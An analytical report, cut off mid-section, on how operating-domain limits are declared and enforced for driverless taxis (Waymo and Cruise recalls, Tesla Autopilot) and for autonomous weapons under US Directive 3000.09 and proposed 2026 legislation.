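Driverless taxis are the largest deployed systems that operate within a declared ODD, and in the United States their failures leave a public record. A company that finds a safety defect must report it as a recall to NHTSA, the road safety agency. Taxi companies usually own their cars and can update them remotely, so recalled cars rarely go to a workshop. Instead, the company changes the software or the conditions in which the cars may drive, and files a report explaining why.

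Developers keep updating the software in these fleets, so each model is frozen only between releases, whereas a certified weapon's model would stay frozen. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reported a fault that followed one such update to NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long had a feature that keeps them out of the way of buses and emergency vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicts the behavior of other road users. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights wrongly calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Waymo knew of 12 resulting citations and no collisions. It sent out a fix between November 5 and 17 and recalled 3,067 systems.

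Freezing the July software would have prevented this fault, but a frozen model also keeps its existing faults. A new release may not fully fix them either. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the school-bus fix had failed, and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

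### A limit that only the driver enforced

The question of whether a declared domain restricts anyone in practice first arose with driver assistance. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, hit a truck crossing a highway in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla had designed Autopilot for highways without cross traffic, but the car did not prevent drivers from using it on other roads.

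The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US crashes but cannot make rules. In 2017 it recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards that limit Level 2 driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not add them. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot hit another crossing truck in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla told the NTSB that ODD limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where using it is acceptable.

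A Level 2 driver remains responsible for the car, but one who has watched the system work well for months on roads it wasn't designed for has little reason to switch it off. In December 2023, during a long NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled more than two million cars. The software update added warnings and checks, but drivers could still turn on Autopilot's steering on roads other than the highways it was intended for. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part. It immediately opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

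An authority therefore cannot treat a domain as the boundary of an approval if only a sentence in the owner's manual enforces it. A driverless-taxi company can enforce a domain more effectively, because it decides where its cars go and can remove a road from the map. The recalls of 2025 and 2026 involved cars that had safety problems despite this control.

### Detecting a hazard and driving on

On April 20, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody in it came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, then drove on at reduced speed. The defect was that on faster roads the software might slow the car for a flooded lane without stopping it. Waymo recalled all 3,791 systems that shared the software.

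A better flood detector would not have helped this car. In an invented example, a system detects 95% of floods and responds correctly to 60% of those, so it handles 57% of floods safely (0.95 × 0.6). Improving detection to 99% raises that only to about 59%, while improving the response to 90% raises it to about 86%. Tests that score only detection would miss most of this system's failures.

A car's response to a problem can also cause harm. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact and began pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition out of traffic, dragging the woman, who was under the car, about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that analyzed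 the crash for Cruise, found that one of the car's cameras had her legs in view throughout, but the software never classified them as part of a person.

The Cruise car had already stopped when it began its fallback of pulling over, and staying there would have been much safer. Pulling over is a good response to many faults, since a car standing in traffic can cause another crash. But it is safe only if nobody is under the car or in its way, and to check this the car relied on perception software that had just misjudged the collision. A safety case that treats pulling over as the safe outcome needs evidence that the car can tell when it should stay stopped.

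Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the state's driverless-car permits, had already suspended the company's driverless operations. Cruise lost its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according to a California State Assembly paper. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

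One of Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 involves a car that apparently stopped following an officer's directions once it could no longer see the officer. Claims Journal reports that the car followed the directions at an intersection, something then briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. The school-bus fault was similar in that the cars stopped correctly but then drove on too early.

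### Redrawing the boundary

On the day of the flood, Waymo narrowed what it calls the "approved scope of operation". It used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude more of the times and places with a high risk of flooding on fast roads. It could do this within hours because the change required no new model. In May, it was still developing a permanent remedy. NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required an amended report describing that remedy.

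Narrowing the domain suits frozen models because it does not change the model, so existing results still hold for the conditions that remain. A new release needs new evidence, as the school-bus fault illustrates. Narrowing the domain may still change the mix of conditions, however. If a company keeps its cars off freeways, they will drive more of their miles on city streets, and a failure rate averaged over both kinds of road will no longer apply.

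The new boundary also has to use conditions that someone can check without the component that failed. Waymo's restriction relied on weather and location, which predict flooding only roughly, so it also excluded many dry roads. Suppose 10 trips in a million would meet a dangerous flood, and a weather rule cancels 20,000 of the million, including 9 of those 10. One car would still meet a flood. A taxi company can usually accept the cancellations, because the passenger can wait or take another car.

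Freeways provide a longer test of the remedy. Waymo began carrying passengers on them in November 2025 (James, 2025, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*). In the following year, its cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes and construction zones.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how the cars recognize and respond to closures |
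| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, starts installing new software on June 16 and starts resuming freeway service on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more incidents in closed lanes | Waymo updates the software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| November 9 | Three cars enter lanes closed off with cones | California bars Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stops freeway rides in its other markets |

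The events of April and May led Waymo to recall 3,871 systems, as described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). For the autumn, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Waymo's November recall report, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 4,488. The date of the last event determines whether the November 6 update had already failed. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) gives November 5 for what seems to be the same event, but the November recall report is probably the better source, and it places the three entries after the update.

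Waymo attributed the May entries to the cars failing to recognize the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognize the closure signs, so better detection would have helped. The flood showed that detection is of little use without the right response, but that lesson applies to only part of the freeway record.

Each time Waymo reopened the freeways, it evidently judged its changes sufficient, but more cars then entered closed lanes. The evidence for those decisions is not in the public record. By the 3/n rule, a company that wanted 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 10,000 would need about 30,000 independent closures without an entry. Between mid-June and late June, Waymo could have come close to that number only in simulation, and the result would be valid only if the simulated closures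 resembled real ones.

A complete ban from freeways is crude, but a car can comply with it using only a map and GPS. To comply with "no closed lanes," the car must recognize cones and signs, and that recognition is what had failed. Planned construction allows a middle course because road agencies know about it in advance. Waymo's June changes included better identification of planned construction zones and more help from remote staff for a car that enters one. The other incident that alarmed California officials involved a rolling roadblock, which no schedule would list. Highway patrol cars were slowing traffic, and a Waymo car tried to overtake them, briefly using the shoulder.

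In California, the DMV approves Waymo's ODD. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* refers to an expanded ODD, including San Diego and Sacramento, that the DMV approved on November 21, 2025. On November 11, 2026, the department modified Waymo's deployment permit to exclude freeways, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It called the company's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction stays until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Waymo told Paoletto (2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) that it had temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets to evaluate its performance.

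One advantage of this arrangement is that the company can shrink its domain in an afternoon but needs approval to enlarge it. The arrangement also depends on the company noticing failures and being able to communicate with its cars. Waymo learned of the first school-bus event through its own monitoring, and it could apply the flood restriction to 3,791 systems in one day because it was in contact with all of them. A vehicle out of contact would keep the boundary it had when it set out.

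### Hazards inside the domain

Several of these failures happened in conditions the cars were supposed to handle, although most discussion of ODDs concerns the danger of leaving them. School buses are the clearest case, because stopping for them is part of ordinary city driving and Waymo had designed specific behavior for them. The Cruise crash happened on the kind of city street where the car drove every night. A pedestrian under the car is extremely rare, but no condition in a typical ODD would exclude it.

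Companies have to state in their crash reports to NHTSA whether the car was within its ODD. In one report from early 2026, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a driverless Waymo car collided with another car while changing lanes on an Arizona freeway. The weather was clear, and the company answered "Yes" to the ODD question. Because the car had not left its declared domain, better detection of domain exits would not have prevented the crash, whichever car caused it.

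Floods and closed lanes are harder to classify. The recall reports do not include Waymo's full ODD, so a reader cannot check whether it excluded them. The freeway was clearly inside the domain until the company restricted it, but no car should be in a lane full of construction workers. The car left the domain by driving across its boundary, whereas the drone in the earlier example left when rain began to fall. A monitor that checks only the current conditions around the car could detect this exit too late, after the car has passed the cones, so it also has to check the planned path.

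NHTSA seems to have recognized the difficulty. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), its letter to Waymo about the school-bus incidents, defines the ODD in almost the same words as J3016. For each incident, NHTSA asked whether the car was operating within the specified ODD and within "any other expected operational limits". It also asked what caused any exit, and how an incident can lead to changes in the ODD. If the car was outside its domain, the company can look at enforcement, but if the car was inside, the company has to improve the system or admit that the domain was too broad.

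Companies have an incentive to claim after a failure that it was outside the domain. They can do this for almost any failure by adding its circumstances to the list of exclusions. Adding exclusions is a reasonable precaution, and the flood restriction probably made Waymo's cars safer. But if an authority judges a system only by its record inside the current domain, it will never count the failures that led to each change. It should count them under the domain that applied at the time.

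### Many cars at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off traffic signals across much of the city. Many Waymo cars stopped at the dark intersections and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributes this to the cars not knowing how to operate without working signals, but Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. According to Waymo, a car sometimes asks a remote employee to confirm that it may proceed, and so many cars asked at once that the requests piled up and the cars waited.

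A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car needs help once every ten hours, and each request takes an employee one minute to answer. The fleet makes 100 requests an hour, and five employees can answer 300. In a power cut, each car might meet a dark signal every five minutes and ask for confirmation at one in ten. The fleet then makes 1,200 requests an hour, four times as many as the employees can answer. The number of new requests falls as more cars get stuck, but by then the stuck cars are blocking the streets.

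Each car could handle a dark traffic signal, at least with occasional help. The problem was that so many cars needed help at once, which an ODD written for a single vehicle doesn't cover. A company could add a fleet-level limit, such as reducing the number of cars on the road when requests for help exceed a certain rate. It could also give the cars more authority to proceed alone, which Waymo said it would do by giving them information about power cuts. That reduces the backlog of requests but removes a human check, so the company needs evidence that the cars are right often enough without it.

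The freeway entries also came in clusters. Five of the six cars in Phoenix entered construction zones on the same day, all seven in the Bay Area did so on one day in May, and three did so on November 9. Identical software in similar cars tends to respond identically to the same cones, so the 13 spring entries, which happened on only three days, count as far fewer than 13 independent trials. For the same reason, a thousand cars safely passing one closure on the same night provide much less evidence than safe passes through a thousand different closures.

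The clusters are a reason to doubt that a radio link will stop cars from repeating an error. Seven of Waymo's cars drove into construction on one day although they were in radio contact. The recall report doesn't give the times, so the cars may have arrived within minutes of one another. To stop the next car, the company would have had to detect the first entry, recognize that it was not a one-off and send out a restriction before that car reached the cones.

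California's DMV has since adopted rules that require companies to answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Officials can also send an electronic request that marks out an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes, which in effect removes it from every car's domain. A car traveling at 30 mph covers a mile in two minutes, so the rule suits a fire or a long power cut better than a hazard one block ahead.

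### Failures without a denominator

Recall reports overrepresent failures, because nobody has a reason to file one when a car handles an exit from its domain well. If a Waymo car detects deep water, stops and takes another route, the event stays in the company's logs. Waymo's count of 7,000 dark signals is a rare exception, and the company published it only after its stuck cars had made the news.

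Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how often cars meet the hazard. Waymo reported 11 closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9. That is a failure rate of 1% if its cars met 1,100 closures in that time, but 0.01% if they met 110,000. Total mileage can't substitute for the number of closures, because most of the 61.5 million miles that the California State Assembly paper gives for Waymo from 2023 on contain no closed lane.

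The size of a recall is also a poor measure of severity. Waymo's report on the flood describes one event involving one empty car, but lists 3,791 systems as defective because they all ran the same software. The increase from 3,067 systems in the school-bus recall to 4,488 in November 2026 partly reflects a growing fleet, and the later recall includes a newer generation of the system. The number of recalls does not show whether the cars are becoming more dangerous either, since a company that monitors its fleet closely and reports minor faults will file more of them. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the school-bus recall, so the decision was partly a judgment about acceptable risk.

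None of this contradicts Waymo's claim, which Rivers cites, that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A fleet can have a much lower overall crash rate and still handle floods or construction badly, because those situations make up a tiny share of its driving. An authority can use the overall rate to judge whether the taxis make the streets safer, but to judge whether a declared boundary works, it needs to know how many times cars reached the boundary and how many times they failed there. In its letter, NHTSA asked how many times each Waymo car had encountered a stopped school bus. The public recall reports contain no equivalent figure for flooded roads or closed lanes.

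## What do military rules require about the environment a weapon is approved for?

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), generally requires a weapon that selects its own targets to have an approval tied to the environment, targets and enemy countermeasures that its developers planned for. Several of the directive's provisions serve the same purpose as an operational design domain, although it never uses that term and has no table of attributes with units and limits.

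The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The drone in the earlier examples is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out one column of trucks and the drone homes in on it. It is autonomous if the operator sends it into a valley to attack any military truck it finds, because the directive does not count a type of vehicle as a specific group.

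### How the approval depends on the environment

Senior officials review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

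Testing must give enough confidence that the weapon works in realistic environments against enemies who adapt and take practicable countermeasures. Testers would need to fly the drone against netting, decoys and jamming, as well as over trucks parked on a dry pasture.

The weapon must also complete each engagement within a time, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must terminate the engagement or get further input from an operator. A commander might give the drone 20 minutes inside a 5 by 5 km box. The drone can enforce both limits with a clock and a position estimate, although jamming can make the estimate wrong. It needs a monitor for rain or smoke to enforce a limit on either, and the directive leaves the choice of monitor to the developer. A drone that has lost its radio link can't get more input, so it must terminate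 the engagement, which a weapon in flight can do in several ways.

The directive defines failure broadly. Its list of causes includes jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", so if a drone strikes a tractor because of smoke it wasn't designed to handle, that still counts as a failure. The definition also says that minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but it gives no figure for an acceptable level. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds.

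The table below compares the directive with the five premises behind a certificate for a frozen model.

| Premise | Closest provision | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The written domain covers the conditions that matter | AI must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and an approval applies to intended environments, targets and countermeasures | Format, units and limits |
| The tests represent actual use | Realistic tests, including possible enemy actions | The mix of conditions and the number of tests |
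| The model performs well enough | Unintended engagements at "acceptable levels" | The acceptable level |
| The weapon stays inside its domain or exits safely | Limits on time and area, termination, and a duty on commanders to use the weapon as tested | How the weapon detects an exit |
| The model in service is the tested one | New tests after changes, and a new review after substantial ones | What counts as substantial |

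A variant of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operational environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from the approved ones. A drone approved to attack trucks in open desert would presumably need another review before its developer adapted it for wooded hills.

However, that clause applies to modified versions. If an army ships the unmodified drone to a snow-covered valley, a strict reader could argue that it is not a variant and needs no new review. The Pentagon may well read the clause more broadly, but it has been largely unforthcoming about how it applies the review to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The process has no public equivalent of a recall report for a driverless taxi, so outsiders cannot judge how tightly the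 approvals describe an environment.

### Weapons that skip the senior review

The Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed installation, or a ship or other platform with people on board, by intercepting sudden or massed attacks, and that engage only materiel (equipment such as missiles and drones);
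- operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, as a jammer does.

The supervised defenses have a narrow domain almost by design. A gun that protects a base from rockets stays in one place, fires at fast objects flying toward it, and has an operator who can stop it. Its developers can survey the surroundings, and few harmless objects behave like a rocket. A ship's gun has the same kind of target but moves between open sea and crowded straits, and an autonomous vehicle can take its defenses almost anywhere. For ships and vehicles, the exemption depends more on the narrow type of target and the operator than on a fixed environment.

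The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is the widest. A drone that homes in on one selected column of trucks can use the same perception model as a drone that searches a whole valley for targets, and it can make the same mistake of identifying a tractor as a target. For missiles that lock on after launch, the directive relies on tactics to make it likely that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. This is an assumption about the environment, and it fails if a tractor joins the column while the missile is in flight.

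Exempt weapons still have to go through realistic testing and the ordinary acquisition process. The program must also document why the weapon qualifies for the exemption, before development and again before fielding. The directive doesn't apply to mines.

### The commander's duty and the urgent waiver

Combatant commanders must use these weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing, certification and approval. This duty applies even where the review of variants does not. For example, sending the unmodified drone over snow is inconsistent with its testing if the tests included no snow. Commanders must also get specific approval before using an exempt weapon outside its exemption, such as using a base's anti-rocket system to attack vehicles on a nearby road.

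A commander enforces the limit on a weapon's operating environment, as a driver does with Tesla's Autopilot. The commander has orders, planning staff and military discipline that a driver lacks, but also stronger reasons to stretch the limit, since soldiers may die if the drone stays on the ground. The commander can also apply the limit only as precisely as the unit's information describes it. A phrase such as "approved for temperate environments" would leave the commander to guess which conditions were tested. The directive requires training on a system's capabilities and limitations, but it does not require a statement of the tested conditions in terms that can be checked.

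The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The waiver clause has no time limit. It covers the review and its criteria, so on a plain reading the commander's duty, the requirement for realistic testing and the legal review still apply. A provision summarized by AGORA, a database of AI legislation, calls for notice to Congress within 30 days of any waiver, with the reasons and the expected duration.

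The waiver is most likely to be used when the evidence is weakest, because urgent needs often involve a new enemy, place or countermeasure. A waiver that named the conditions in which the weapon had been tested, and expired after a few months, would at least keep some limit on the approval while more evidence was gathered.

### Rapid reprogramming and frozen models

The Department of Defense requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new input data. Before the weapon is fielded, reviewers must see a demonstration that reprogramming is fast enough to correct unintended behavior discovered in service. They must also verify that a monitoring regime can identify changes in the environment, the data inputs and the weapon's use that could contribute to failures.

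These rules allow a developer to keep a model's weights fixed within each release and still replace releases quickly. But quick replacement makes it harder to accumulate evidence, because the count of clean trials restarts with each retrained model. Changes after initial operational testing require enough further testing to show that critical safety features still work. If the changes make the algorithms substantially different, the weapon also needs new senior reviews before development and before fielding.

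A program could avoid those reviews by keeping each update small, even though twenty small updates can produce a model quite unlike the one the officials approved. The directive compares a variant with the approved system, so the accumulated difference should count, provided someone keeps measuring it.

If nobody can communicate with a munition after launch, reprogramming helps only munitions launched later. Such a munition also returns no data, which weakens monitoring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army launches 40 a day and new enemy camouflage raises the share of strikes on the wrong object from 2% to 16%. If another drone happens to film one strike in ten, the army can expect to have footage of two wrong strikes after about 125 launches, or three days. If every munition sent back its last pictures, the army could expect to see two wrong strikes in less than eight hours.

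Engineers might then need nine more days to collect pictures, retrain and test the model, and distribute it. By then the army would have launched 480 munitions with the old model, and about 77 would have hit the wrong object. If the commander stopped using the weapon after three days, about 20 would have hit the wrong object. Stopping requires no new model, as Waymo's flood restriction showed, but a commander under attack may have no other weapon available.

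Information for monitoring such a weapon therefore has to come from reconnaissance of strike sites, captured enemy equipment, test shots, or similar weapons that do have a link. The directive doesn't require the data to come from the weapon itself, so a munition without a link can comply. Compliance would protect later targets but would not affect a munition already in flight.

### British policy, the Red Cross and legal reviews

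The American standard for human control, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is looser than officials sometimes suggest. The directive defines autonomous weapons as ones that engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it sets out how to approve them. Yet a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop.

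The United Kingdom's standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The standard comes from the November 13, 2024 version of JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the 2022 paper that sets out the wider British policy, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", which can take the form of real-time supervision or of operating limits that people set in advance. A munition without a communications link could therefore satisfy British policy through its limits alone. The quality of those limits then matters much more, because no supervisor can compensate for a bad one.

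The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants binding international rules on autonomous weapons. In its 2021 position, it proposed banning those that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limiting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use, for instance to places without civilians. It also called for human supervisors who can intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

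The American directive also limits time and area, but only to what the commander and operator intend, so a commander could plan a six-hour search over a whole district. An ICRC-style rule could set a limit that no commander may exceed.

A simple estimate shows why duration and area matter. If civilian vehicles enter an area independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per square kilometer per hour, a weapon that searches an area $A$ for a time $T$ can expect this many to arrive:

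$$N = \lambda A T.$$

At an invented rate of 0.02 arrivals per km² per hour, a two-hour search over 100 km² would see an average of 4 arrivals, with a 98% chance ($1 - e^{-4}$) of at least one. A half-hour search over 25 km² would see an average of 0.25, with about a 22% chance of at least one. The smaller search exposes far fewer civilians to a possible mistake, whether or not the drone can tell a tractor from a truck, but it is also less likely to find the enemy. The estimate fails when arrivals are not independent, as when forty refugee families travel together.

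A limit on situations is harder for the drone itself to enforce, because the drone would have to recognize civilians using the same perception whose reliability is in doubt. A planner can use a map to exclude towns and main roads, but the map will not show a family sheltering in a barn.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties, including the United Kingdom, to determine in advance whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The ICRC advises assessing the weapon in its normal or expected use. The reviewer therefore needs to know where and how the military plans to use it, much as a safety assessor needs an ODD. A drone that often confuses tractors with trucks might be lawful on a front line that farmers have left but unlawful in a valley at harvest time.

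The United States is not a party to the protocol, but the directive requires a preliminary legal review before development, another before fielding, and legal reviews of intended modifications. Lawyers reviewing a learned model depend on its test results. If the tests include no tractors, the lawyers have no error rate for tractors, and a finding that the weapon can distinguish military from civilian vehicles goes beyond the evidence.

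### The 2026 rewrite

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by September 3, followed by a review every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). No new version appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force.

The memorandum's definitions give some idea of what the new text may contain. It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", which fits an approval within a stated domain. Its definition of robustness includes maintaining a level of performance "outside intended operating conditions". If the new directive made this a testing requirement, developers would have to measure how their weapons fail outside the domain. This would be an improvement, because they rarely do so now. The danger is that a commander may take the word "robust"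 as permission to use a weapon anywhere.

The memorandum also calls for all national security AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A munition without a data link does not meet that definition in flight, unless the ability to correct the next release counts. Another provision, which suits frozen models well, requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

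Opinions differ on how worrying the rewrite is. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, questioned in a letter whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and warned that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusts the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys. But a drone that destroys every truck and also the occasional tractor could look reliable to its users, so their interest in reliability may not protect the tractor.

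Congress is considering putting much of the directive into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the text that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on June 10 as part of the annual defense bill. The text would write the existing review into law and specify criteria for testing. Systems would have to allow supervision, provide ways to intervene or terminate, and keep records of how they selected targets. A repository would collect failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The repository would be more informative than recall reports, but calculating a failure rate would still require the number of uses.

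The committee text largely follows a bill by Senators Coons and Reed, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which differs from the directive in ways that matter for a bounded approval:

- An approval would last three years. A fixed term suits a frozen model, but an enemy can change its camouflage in a week.
- A "substantially similar variant" of an approved system would count as approved. This clause compares the systems and does not repeat the directive's list of environments, targets and countermeasures.
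- The exemption for supervised defense drops the directive's restriction to installations and platforms with people on board. As drafted, exempt systems would also escape the bill's testing criteria, whereas the directive exempts them only from the senior review.
- Operators would have to monitor deployed weapons consistently and keep a means of deactivating them. A weapon without continuous monitoring could get an exception if the secretary of defense, after a full review, found it safer and more reliable for its intended use than approved, supervised alternatives, and no congressional defense committee objected within 30 days.

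That last exception is the part of the bill that most directly addresses the munition that nobody can reach. It requires a comparison for a particular use, which is meaningful only if it states the conditions. For example, an unsupervised drone might be safer than a supervised one over open desert, where jamming would disrupt the operator's control, but more dangerous in a village. The bill keeps the requirement for rapid reprogramming, so it does not resolve the conflict with frozen models.

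The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would have the Pentagon extend the directive to AI that supports operational planning and target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

Neither version appears to have become law by early December. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists a motion to take up the Senate bill as withdrawn on July 23. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a November 30 memo that still allowed for Congress not passing legislation for the proposed command. The Senate's defense bill provides for a similar command.

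Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by two-thirds. The Senate text would make this office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic environments against adaptive adversaries. The office already approves operational test plans for major programs and sets standards for collecting data after fielding under the current directive. It would probably have to examine fewer weapons with a third of its budget, or rely more on tests that the military services run on weapons they want to field.

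## Can a contested battlefield be specified tightly enough?

A contested battlefield can probably be specified tightly enough for some weapons. A tight domain works best when the enemy cannot leave the domain without ceasing to be a threat. A missile attacking a ship has to fly toward the ship, and a radar has to transmit to be useful, but a military truck can do its job under netting, in smoke or next to a farm. The domain is therefore much harder to bound for a camera drone that searches for trucks than for a gun that defends a ship.

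### Conditions that an enemy chooses

On a battlefield, the enemy decides many of the conditions a weapon meets, whereas rain and low sun at an airport occur by chance. The enemy can lay smoke, move at dusk or park among trees, and all of these may fall within the written operational design domain.

The enemy also creates conditions that the domain's author never listed. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and fake artillery, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report by Kate Bondar for the think tank CSIS, based on dozens of interviews. As attack drones became common, soldiers strung mesh between poles and welded cages over their vehicles (Chivers, 2025, *The New York Times Magazine*). CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, an article about a Ukrainian drone unit, reports that Russian troops now normally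 use motorcycles and quad bikes, which are harder to detect. A network frozen in 2022 to find trucks and armored vehicles might have no category for a soldier on a motorcycle, and civilians ride motorcycles too.

An enemy gains most by finding out where a particular model fails. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024) describes a way to design vehicle camouflage that defeats an object detector, using simulated images. The camouflage succeeded nearly 100% of the time, even when the vehicle was partly hidden. This is a laboratory result, and to match it an army would probably need a copy of the drone's model or a similar one. It might get one from wreckage. Chivers mentions a Russian intelligence report based on dissecting a damaged Bumblebee, a drone that can finish its attack without a pilot. Encrypting the software makes such copying harder, according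 to CSIS, but an enemy can also learn where the model fails by watching which vehicles the drones don't attack.

Freezing increases the reward for this work, because a pattern that defeats one drone will tend to defeat every drone with the same weights until the next release. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 Institute for Defense Analyses paper, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training may fail in the same way across a whole force, possibly at the same time.

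The written domain would be valuable to an enemy. If a manual allows attacks only in daylight and at least 500 m from any building, an enemy with a copy will move at night and park beside houses. A taxi company can publish its ODD without this risk, but an army has to keep the document secret and still make sure that every commander who uses the weapon knows its limits.

### No data from the next war

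Developers have to test a weapon with data from past wars, exercises and simulations. CSIS describes how the X2, a drone made by the American company Skydio, followed US military requirements from the early 2010s that assumed places like Iraq and Afghanistan, where there was little jamming. In Ukraine in 2022, Russian forces could easily jam the X2 because it used fixed radio frequencies. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times over the next two years to help them design a successor. The fault was in the radio rather than a neural network, but a perception model trained for the previous war's conditions has the same weakness.

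Pictures of military targets are also scarce. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) points out that pedestrians and streetlights are much easier to photograph than Chinese or Russian missiles.

Synthetic images can fill some of the gap. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, adapted an image generator to military vehicles using as few as eight real images of each type. They prompted it for conditions such as desert, snow, mud, dust storms and fog, and the added images improved detection. This helps when the developer knows about a condition but has no images of it. Because someone has to describe each condition to the generator, the method can't cover a tactic that nobody has thought of.

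Ukrainian developers deal with the problem by training small models that they can quickly retrain on new pictures from the front. CSIS considers such continuous updates necessary for accuracy. Retraining improves the drones' performance but makes them harder to certify, because each new model restarts the count of clean trials.

### Too many states to sample

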